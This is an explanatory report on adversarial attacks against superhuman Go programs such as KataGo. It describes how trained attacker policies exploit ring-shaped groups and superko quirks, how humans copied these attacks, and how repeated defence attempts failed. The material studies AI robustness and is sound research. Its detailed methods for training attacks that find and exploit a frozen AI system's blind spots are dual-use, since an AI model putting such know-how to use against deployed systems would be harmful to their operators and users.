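Some Go players dismissed the result because it depended on a quirk of the rules, according to the forum post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. KataGo trained on varied rules and was told which ones applied, and the rules used in the attack were at least as common in training as any other set. The team had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass the way a person would. Gleave, McLean and colleagues add in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the weakness may have lasted for years because it never made KataGo lose a game against a person.

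The reply is correct about KataGo's training, since the program misjudged a game whose rules it had been given. But the objectors were right that a person could not have beaten KataGo this way in a normal game.

The passing attack also behaved as a search-horizon failure should. A second pass ends the game at once, so even a brief search that tries the pass will find the true score. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits and to 0% at 32. When the attacker could predict KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

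Timbers and colleagues' attack on their copy of AlphaZero also exploited a badly timed pass, but it still worked when the copy used more search. Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 90% against the copy without search and 65% against it at 800 visits. The copy's strength is unclear because it never played against people or KataGo. Their estimates, based on comparisons with other programs, range from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016.

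Gleave and colleagues say that two teams found distinct exploits in two programs, and they consider this strong evidence against AlphaZero's whole approach. But Timbers and colleagues' attack looks similar to the passing attack on KataGo, since both relied on computer scoring of stones that people would have removed.

To stop the passing attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory it can no longer lose. The patched KataGo was about as strong as the original, and the passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. The team then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and this one won by capturing stones.

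### A ring captured from both sides

The new attack is called the cyclic attack because it targets a group of stones that forms a closed ring. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black and examined 1,600 positions before each move.

The attacker opened with poor moves, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker started building a small, square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the attacker played close to the edges and let KataGo take over the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped later, because KataGo tends to ignore moves in areas where it is already strong.

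KataGo surrounded the small group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker built a wall around the ring, which took more than a hundred moves. The ring was then caught between the small group inside it and the wall outside.

KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move at any time before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after the attacker's move 189 the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo never recovered.

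This plan is slow but hardly deceptive. Every stone is visible, and a person of KataGo's usual strength would have seen the threat long before it was serious. The attacker needs time to build its wall, and gets it because KataGo wrongly rates the ring as safe.

The attack also needs enough space to form the ring. The attacker trained on boards of several sizes, but in tests it won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

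### Results against deeper search

In all the games below, the attacker examined 600 positions before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (original version) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million (original version) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (original version) | 50 | 72% |

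The attacker did at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so the patch had not created the weakness. The last two rates each have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, and chance alone could explain the difference between them. The evidence is clearer that KataGo does better with at least a million visits than with 4,096.

Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many when it beat the professionals.

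The attacker beat KataGo while searching less than KataGo did. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the attacker did best with between 128 and 600. More search did not help the attacker and may have made it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead.

But the attacker's search also assumed that KataGo would reply without searching, and extra visits would not fix that flaw. In four of ten lost games that Pelrine examined, the attacker could have captured the ring, or was one correct move from being able to, but let it escape. In some cases it had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

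The team tested this explanation on five positions from other games, in which the attacker had lost a winning position against KataGo playing with a million visits. The attacker's search found the right move in two of the five positions when it gave its simulated KataGo 10 visits, and in all five when it gave it 100,000. Predicting KataGo more accurately therefore helped in positions where more search of the usual kind did not.

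### Too little search or a wrong estimate

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning look at first like a clear case of the horizon effect. For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo predicts a win with more than 99% confidence. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the attacker captures the ring.

At 4,096 visits, a Go program follows its preferred lines much further than one move. If the network rates the ring as safe, a move that protects it seems to waste a turn, and the search may barely examine what happens if the ring is left unprotected. A wrong estimate by the network can therefore make the search look shallower than it is.

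More search did correct some of the mistakes. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then searched these positions again with more visits:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

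These games came from an earlier version of the attacker, which had never trained against KataGo at more than 256 visits. After training against up to 131,072 visits, the attacker set deeper traps. In 25 wins against KataGo with little search, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it happened. In 25 wins by the fully trained attacker against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

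Shallow traps had not worked against KataGo when it used search. About 40% of the way through training, the attacker was winning with a different trick, in which KataGo let a large group run out of liberties. KataGo could usually still save the group until the very last move. The trick worked well against KataGo without search, but it almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

The search horizon limits which traps work, but it is a poor explanation for the losses as a whole. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with a million visits, and reran the search with a billion visits per position. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

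Eight or so moves is a short way to look ahead in Go. No program can examine all of the roughly 10^19 sequences of that length, but strong players can look that far by considering only the few that matter. KataGo has the computing power to do the same, but its network directs the search to other sequences.

The best evidence that the fault lies in the network comes from positions that differ by a single stone. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game in which KataGo's ring was already doomed, and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed. This changed the score by at most a point, and the best moves and each group's liberties and life-or-death status stayed the same. Yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few sets of values in one late layer of the network.

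The capture is equally close whether or not the ring is closed, so a short search horizon would affect both positions equally. But KataGo goes badly wrong only when the ring is closed. Closing the ring, like masking the runner's view of its attacker in the wrestling experiments, changes one feature of the situation without changing the agent's ability to plan.

A position that Wang and colleagues built by hand suggests that KataGo can also have trouble with long plans. Black has several columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at once. Otherwise, Black connects any two columns. Once all the columns are connected, Black can capture a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

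The team guesses that Black's plan is simple but that Black must follow it for many moves without a single mistake. Such a position would not arise in a normal game, so it is of little use to someone trying to beat KataGo.

### Why a ring looks safe

Wu has suggested how the network goes wrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone over many layers. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack, Wu describes a simple method the network could have learned, in which each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one side and passes the result to the other.

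This works if the group has ends or branches, because each liberty reaches the total once. In a ring, the total returns to where it started, and the network may add the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties could seem to have twelve or eighteen, enough to be in no danger. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

Training would have put little pressure on the network to learn it. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. In professional play, a notable case comes up once every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are extremely common and cause no trouble.

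The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his theory. KataGo handles surrounded groups well as long as the stones around them do not form a ring, and its mistakes disappear when someone edits the position to break the ring. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

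The experiments with one changed stone strongly support the claim that the ring itself matters. They don't show that KataGo counts liberties twice, which Wu offered as a hypothesis. Either way, such positions had rarely come up in KataGo's self-play, and the method it had learned failed on them. The rival to the short-horizon explanation predicts this kind of error.

### Simple and random attacks

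Wang and colleagues also tested whether KataGo would lose to any sufficiently strange play. They wrote four simple attackers that involved no training:

- One chose random legal moves anywhere on the board.
- One played random moves as close to the edge as possible.
- One filled the board in a spiral from the outside.
- One copied KataGo's moves in mirror image across the diagonal.

The attacker that kept to the edge won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo without search. None of the four attackers did well once KataGo searched with even 4 visits. Against the patched KataGo, they almost always failed even when it played without search, though the mirror strategy won very occasionally.

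Random play had more success against an earlier version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training. Without search, this version lost every game to the random attacker and to the one that played at the edge. It beat both once it had the patch, so they had been winning because it passed at the wrong time.

The cyclic attacker won because it had learned over about a million games which odd positions KataGo misjudged. Odd play alone was not enough, as in the wrestling experiments.

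### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

The attacker trained only against versions of KataGo, but the team also tested it against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so these opponents often played moves it had not predicted.

Those rates are low and based on few wins, but a beginner should not win any games. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the paper's authors calculates that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top professional would rank in the top 250.

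Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on test positions with large rings, and all of them made the same massive errors as KataGo. He thinks the attacker did worse against the other programs mainly because it had not trained against them, and so had not learned how to lead them into such positions. Different programs also prefer different moves, which may make the ring easier or harder to form.

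### Kellin Pelrine's fourteen wins

A person can adapt to a program's habits better than the frozen attacker could. Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack from the attacker's game records. He then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot then available on KGS, a public Go server. He had no computer help during the games, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

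Pelrine also won when he gave the bot a head start of three, five and then nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move.

He followed much the same steps as the attacker. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he set up his inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had reached a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

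Pelrine had to secure enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win him the game, and to make the capture certain before KataGo's estimate changed. That takes some skill at Go. Other people have since used the same attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Nick Sibicky, a Go teacher, demonstrated it in a YouTube video in April 2023.

KataGo had been in public use for more than three years before anyone is known to have exploited this weakness. Professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. If a strategy that won Pelrine 14 of 15 games were easy to find, they would almost certainly have found it. So people can beat a superhuman Go program quite reliably with this strategy, but they had to learn it from a trained attacker.

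### A champion that beginners beat

The attacker is a very weak player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The team also ran it for a month on the KGS Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu.

FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, points out on its page *Human games* that the test was unfair in one way, because the attacker had no model of its human opponents and predicted their replies from KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attacker does badly even against some versions of KataGo.

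One of those is a very early and much weaker version. Partway through training, the attacker was winning consistently against the final KataGo without search, while its results against the early version got worse. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save its large group, even though it was no better at detecting the danger. The final KataGo had learned not to make such moves.

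No single rating can describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo but loses to novices. It wins 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which would normally imply a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and KataGo at that setting is already far stronger than any person.

These results form the circle that challenges Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The challenge is serious but limited, because the circle includes a superhuman program but its other members are a novice and an attacker with a novice's rank. Czarnecki and colleagues propose something closer to the claim that circles are rare among players who are all very strong, and this circle does not show otherwise.

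The circle also affects how researchers measure strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of KataGo's level assume that ratings carry over from one pair of opponents to the next. That assumption is probably safe for programs that all play normal Go, but it is unsafe for a program trained to beat a single victim.

### The argument over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*. The author changed the title after readers objected that solving a game means finding perfect play, which no one has done for Go. The new title makes the stronger claim that the programs don't play better than people at all if strong human players can beat them.

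One commenter on the post had also called the original title and framing misleading, because a KataGo-style program had found the winning strategy using a large amount of computing power. The commenter imagined someone querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a line that beats him, and thought it debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. Another reader replied that chess players already study opponents with computers, and that anyone who found a refutation of Carlsen's favourite opening this way would play it.

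The comparison with Carlsen is imperfect because he would stop playing the opening after a loss or two, while a frozen KataGo will make the same mistake against the ring in every game. Pelrine also had to understand the attack well enough to carry it out from positions he had never seen, so memorising a line would not have been enough.

The researchers' wording has shifted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, claimed wins against a "near-superhuman" KataGo. By July 2024, Adam Gleave was using the phrase "typically superhuman", as reported in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. Wu told the same reporter that strong Go programs are superhuman on average, but not in the worst cases. Many Go players see no need for the qualification. In a 2026 interview with Lantz, in *Go Lives*, the teacher Nate Morse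 called KataGo "100% superhuman".

Wu's distinction is the most useful of these because it separates KataGo's average results from its exploitability. KataGo falls short of even a lenient worst-case standard, since a strong amateur who has studied the attack can beat it in most games. No professional is known to have a weakness that lets novices win 97% of the time. A strict worst-case standard would be too demanding, because a perfect opponent would also beat every human champion.

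## Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo may lose to the cyclic attack because its training games rarely contained large rings of stones, so the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. David Wu, KataGo's developer, started doing this in December 2022, the month the researchers told him about the attack. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the attacker's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other rings that the program misjudged. Even 0.08% was a large change, because Wu had estimated that dangerous rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games.

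*Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website, reports that the KataGo network of May 2023 beat the old attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search. The researchers then resumed the attacker's training against this network. After about 30% more training steps, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. KataGo had learned to defend the rings it had seen in training much better than rings in general.

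### What would count as a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: Wu's training on hand-picked positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. Several of these researchers had worked on the original attack.

They wanted a program that doesn't make losing mistakes an ordinary player would easily avoid, and that takes a lot of computing power to beat. A program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so an attacker that aims to win half its games never needs more computing power than its victim's training used. The closer an attacker's required computing power is to that limit, the better the defence. Finally, a good program should be able to correct its mistakes by searching more.

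When Tseng and colleagues calculate the computing power used to train an attacker, they include the training of any earlier attacker it started from. They also give a higher figure for KataGo's own training than Wang and colleagues did. They estimate that training the original attacker took about 10% as much computing power as training its victim, compared with 14% in the earlier paper.

### Training on hand-picked positions

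The first defence was Wu's training on cyclic positions. The strongest KataGo network of December 2023 had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the one from May. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against a succession of KataGo's newest networks, ending with those of that December, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that Wu's training had removed many of the weak positions, so that only a narrow attack still worked consistently.

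The team also found an attack that does not use a ring, which they call the gift attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

The team then trained the 2023 attacker further against the May 2024 network, using 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. The attacker learned to build a larger, oblong ring. KataGo lost 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as this network needs to play at a superhuman level.

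| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's total cost (share of KataGo's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096 and 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

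Wu's training made KataGo harder to beat, since no later attacker matched the original attacker's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. But the last network in the table, which had trained the most on rings, lost more often than the one before it, partly because the team happened to find a better attack. The large-ring attacker also did better than its predecessor against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games.

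The same remedy had worked for the flying dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it until Wu added positions from it to the training games. Its main lines are practical to cover because the opening starts from the same few moves each time. Rings are harder to cover because they can form almost anywhere on a large board, in many sizes and with many different groups inside them.

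### Two stones for nothing

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position. The rule exists to stop games from going on forever.

The attacker first prepares a group that looks dead, with a single KataGo stone beside it. KataGo then adds a second stone next to the first, and the attacker captures both by playing one stone. Playing where its own first stone had been would let KataGo recapture that stone, but it would also leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo added the second stone, so the superko rule forbids it. KataGo has to play elsewhere, which gives the attacker time to secure a second eye, the second enclosed empty point that a group needs to live. KataGo then loses territory it had counted as its own.

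These games used positional superko, which forbids repeating an earlier arrangement of stones regardless of whose turn it is. Another version of the rule forbids the repetition only if the same player is to move. KataGo could recapture under that version, because the old arrangement would return with the other player to move.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Even without superko, the gift would gain KataGo nothing. Tseng and colleagues don't explain why KataGo offers the gift.

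*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the attacker completed an eye at the top of the board, which made it disastrous to offer stones there again. KataGo did so at move 344, and the attacker's dead group came back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

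Search corrects this mistake much more easily than the one behind the ring attack. The damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, and the attacker's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. The gift attack therefore resembles the earlier passing attack, where a short search horizon limited KataGo. But the failure still begins with a misjudgement, because the network has to propose a pointless move.

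Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from these games. But the gift attacker won no games against the 2022 network, even when it used only 4 visits. Evidently, a network can have the weakness even if this attacker can't exploit it, so an attacker's failure against a new opponent is poor evidence that the opponent is safe.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Someone has to discover a weakness before Wu can add positions that show it. Tseng and colleagues automated this process for their second defence. They started with the undefended KataGo network from 2022 and the original ring attacker. In each round, KataGo trained against a frozen copy of the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. AlphaStar's league had used exploiters similarly, but with many opponents at once.

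KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained with, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. Finding new attacks was much harder, and over nine rounds it took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days that the defence took.

The defence made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final version was rated about 107 points below the network it started from and lost 66% of games against that network. It was still far stronger than any person.

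Three attackers that it had never met in training beat it:

| Attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Total cost (share of KataGo's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | not given | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" attacker | 81% | 4% | not given | 5% |
| "Stall" attacker | 91% | 5% | not given | 9% |

The ninth-round attacker was trained in the same sequence as the others, but the team used it only for testing, so KataGo never trained on it. The attacker built a small, almost minimal group inside the ring. Its training compute includes that used for the original attacker and all eight earlier rounds.

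The other two attackers better represent an outsider because they never played the versions of KataGo from the rounds in between. The atari attacker started from an early version of the original attacker, and the stall attacker started from the finished version. Both then trained against the final KataGo. The stall attacker opened by passing several times. The atari attacker is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, which means the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won by exploiting a normally good habit of KataGo's. Players often link stones with a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-space gap. If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender plays at the other and the stones stay connected.

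The atari attacker led KataGo to build a ring that contained several of these joints, then surrounded the ring. When the attacker threatened to cut one joint, KataGo connected it as usual. That move filled the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captured the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the attacker had left in atari.

More search almost eliminated the two attacks that used less compute. It probably helped KataGo find the refutation because the network had learned enough about rings to sometimes direct the search to the right moves. Extra visits had rarely helped the undefended KataGo in this way. The atari, stall and gift attackers each won between 13% and 29% of games against KataGo at 512 visits while doing no search themselves, so the attacks didn't work simply because the attackers searched more than KataGo.

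That protection was incomplete. Although the ninth-round attacker trained against KataGo at no more than 512 visits, its attack still worked at 65,536. Two attackers trained with little compute failed at 4,096 visits, but other such attackers might succeed. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deeper search.

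Repeated rounds of adversarial training seem to have given KataGo a more general defense than training on hand-picked positions had. The ninth-round attacker won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits without having trained against it. The attacker trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the repeatedly trained KataGo.

To a person, though, the ring attacks are all the same. A player who knows the idea captures the attacker's weak group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do this almost every time. KataGo had to learn each variant almost separately, even after playing thousands of games in which the result depended on a ring.

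### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

The third defence used a vision transformer to test Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks encourage the mistake because they process the board locally. A vision transformer divides the board into small squares, and each can draw information from all the others in a single layer. If local processing caused the weakness, a transformer should be more likely to avoid it.

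The team trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch through self-play. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation. They estimate that at 65,536 visits its rating was slightly above the highest human rating on record.

Its results against people broadly support that estimate. On the KGS server, a version adapted to play faster reached ninth place. It also played two professionals, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li. *Vision transformer* explains that the program lost the first game to Li after falling behind in the flying dagger, the opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. The team had not trained the program on Wu's corrective positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game and lost.

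The original ring attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had never played a transformer before. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained only briefly. The further training alone took about 73% as much compute as the transformer's training.

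The team also built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning but the transformer misjudged a ring of stones. At 512 visits, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The same change had corrected the estimates of convolutional networks. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly.

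So a network can have this weakness without being convolutional. A much deeper transformer might still avoid it, but the errors on small boards make this less likely, because information has less distance to travel there. Tseng and colleagues mention another group's network that combines both designs. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it still made mistakes.

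In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, Wu had blamed both convolutional networks and a lack of data. The transformer result weakens the first part of his explanation but not the second, because a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works for ordinary groups and fails for rings, if its training games rarely penalise the error.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, because an agent and its copy share the same blind spot and neither is likely to exploit it. In their tests, the transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger, so more self-play of the usual kind was not fixing the problem.

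### Which attacks a person can learn

Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the original attack by hand, studied the records of four newer attacks and tried to copy them without computer help during the games. The attack on the transformer was the easiest to copy. He beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by giving the groups around the ring many liberties, so the program would have had to detect the danger early.

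The large ring was also fairly easy to learn. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network, playing at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt. He had to make the group inside the ring large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

The ring with the fixed inner shape took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. KataGo kept detecting the danger in time, so he added a deception. Near the end, he played a move that threatened to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. Capturing the tail was valuable in itself, and KataGo did not prevent it. KataGo could still have saved the ring on its next move by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere.

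This is the clearest case in KataGo's history of a person hiding a threat behind another purpose. Pelrine thinks similar double threats could overcome deeper search, because KataGo would have to look further ahead to see that it could not answer both. KataGo still made the critical mistake when the team gave it 4,096 visits. The trained attacker doesn't seem to use this trick, so Pelrine used deception to make up for something he could not copy from it.

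He could make the gift attack work only when KataGo used a single visit. At 256 and 512 visits he prepared the right positions, but KataGo never offered the stones. He suspects that KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it but not search the area closely enough to find the attacker's reply. KataGo plays elsewhere if there are valuable moves there; otherwise it searches the gift more carefully and finds the reply. The trained attacker can balance the whole board precisely enough at 512 visits, but a person seems unable to. In the ring attacks, a person mainly needs to control the area around the ring.

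### Newer networks and Ke Jie's claim

KataGo has continued to improve. A larger kind of network came out in May 2024, according to KataGo's training log. The team did not attack it because they would have had to adapt their software. Two more strong networks followed in March and April 2026.

KataGo's release notes up to May 2026 list no new defence against ring attacks (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026). An experimental feature from October 2025 helps with blind spots during analysis. If a user steps forward through a line and KataGo discovers a move it had missed, it can use that discovery when the user steps back. Players can't step back in a real game, so the feature would do little against an opponent.

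The May 2026 release also added experimental support for training transformers. Later that year, KataGo released transformer networks for general use, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. AI Sensei says these networks misread complicated fights less often. KaTrain, a program for studying Go, has since moved to KataGo version 1.18.1.

No one appears to have published a trained attack on these newer networks. Their higher ratings are weak evidence of how they would do against one, because KataGo calculates ratings from games between its own networks, which may share a weakness. The earlier transformer's losses are also a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem. Wu's continuing additions to the training games may have helped, but measuring how much would require a new attack.

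In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese Go professional with eight world titles, said that people could now beat the best programs. He said this in a livestream, according to a user's post on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His advice was to play like a fool. By his account, researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same by playing messy moves that the program follows until it is worn down. He said this worked even when the program started with nine extra stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it when they played.

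Much of this matches the ring attack, including Pelrine's win with a nine-stone handicap. But the post includes no game record and leaves unclear which program Ke Jie had beaten and whether he had played such a game himself. His claim about AlphaGo also can't be checked from later programs alone. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, but he would still have needed to steer it into a suitable position.

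His advice to play foolishly is misleading as a general method. In tests by Wang and colleagues, random and careless play did badly once KataGo used any search. The ring attacker's moves look foolish because KataGo's usual opponents would not play them, but the moves build a particular shape that the network evaluates incorrectly.

### What the failed repairs mean for other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable setting for building a reliable AI system. KataGo is far better than people on average, and an opponent can influence it only through legal moves. Because one side's gain in Go is the other's loss, playing well against ordinary opponents need not conflict with playing well against attackers. They conclude that if simple defences fail in Go, developers should expect greater difficulty in less controlled settings. In *Beyond the Board*, their summary for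 general readers, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) are particularly concerned about AI in critical infrastructure.

One objection is that Go is a poor guide to practical tasks. Dangerous rings are very rare in normal games, yet a mistake about one can lose the entire game. Few practical tasks may combine such a rare pattern with such a severe penalty. The attackers could also practise for millions of games against a frozen program and query its network freely. An operator could make an attack harder by limiting access or continuing to update the system.

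The repairs failed more because KataGo's examples of ring attacks lacked variety than because there were too few of them. In the repeated rounds, almost a fifth of its new games were against a ring attacker, yet it still lost to rings with a different group inside. The same problem could arise in any system whose developers fix faults one at a time. But the experiments cover only Go programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, so they are weak evidence of how often other systems would have similar faults, or how serious those faults would be.

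The team thinks the problem may be solvable. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the remaining variants, but this would require a much faster way of finding attacks. They also suggest training methods that search for a wider range of strategies, such as PSRO, although PSRO did little to protect the Street Fighter agents.

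Another proposal is to let the program keep learning while opponents try to exploit it. This would remove the advantage that Pelrine and the trained attackers had in playing a frozen KataGo. An attacker would have to find new variants faster than the program learned to stop them. In the team's experiments, finding a new attack took far more computing power than learning to defend against it.

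## Lee Sedol against AlphaGo and Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo with a repeatable trick he had learned from a program trained to attack it. Two professionals have won games against top Go programs in formal matches without such a trick. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, won one of five games against DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016, without a handicap. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in July 2026, but he started each game with two extra stones on the board.

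### Move 78

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned first from games between human experts and then from games against versions of itself. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo used separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, whereas AlphaZero uses one for both.

Lee looked for weaknesses in AlphaGo but lost the first three games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, later recalled that Lee created a double ko in the third game. In a double ko, the players can keep recapturing single stones in two places. Earlier Go programs had handled this badly, but AlphaGo handled it correctly and won.

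In the fourth game, on 13 March, AlphaGo played Black and had a strong position for the first half. At move 78, Lee played a wedge near the centre, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's. The professional commentator Michael Redmond called the move brilliant and said it enabled Lee to win (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016). Google later estimated from AlphaGo's data that the chance of anyone playing it was 1 in 10,000.

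AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate "dived" at move 87 (WGBH, *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). AlphaGo never recovered, and Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

AlphaGo had barely searched move 78 before Lee played it, because it had given the move a low probability. In the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude points out that a program can usually reuse its earlier analysis when the opponent makes an expected move. This time AlphaGo had little to reuse, but it could still search the new position during its own turn, so surprise doesn't fully explain its bad reply.

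The search and the estimate were probably both at fault. The position was already bad after move 79, but the value network's estimate did not reflect this until move 87. Searching the right line that far would have revealed the problem, as would an accurate estimate at move 79. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said that the policy network had failed to guide the search to the correct continuation.

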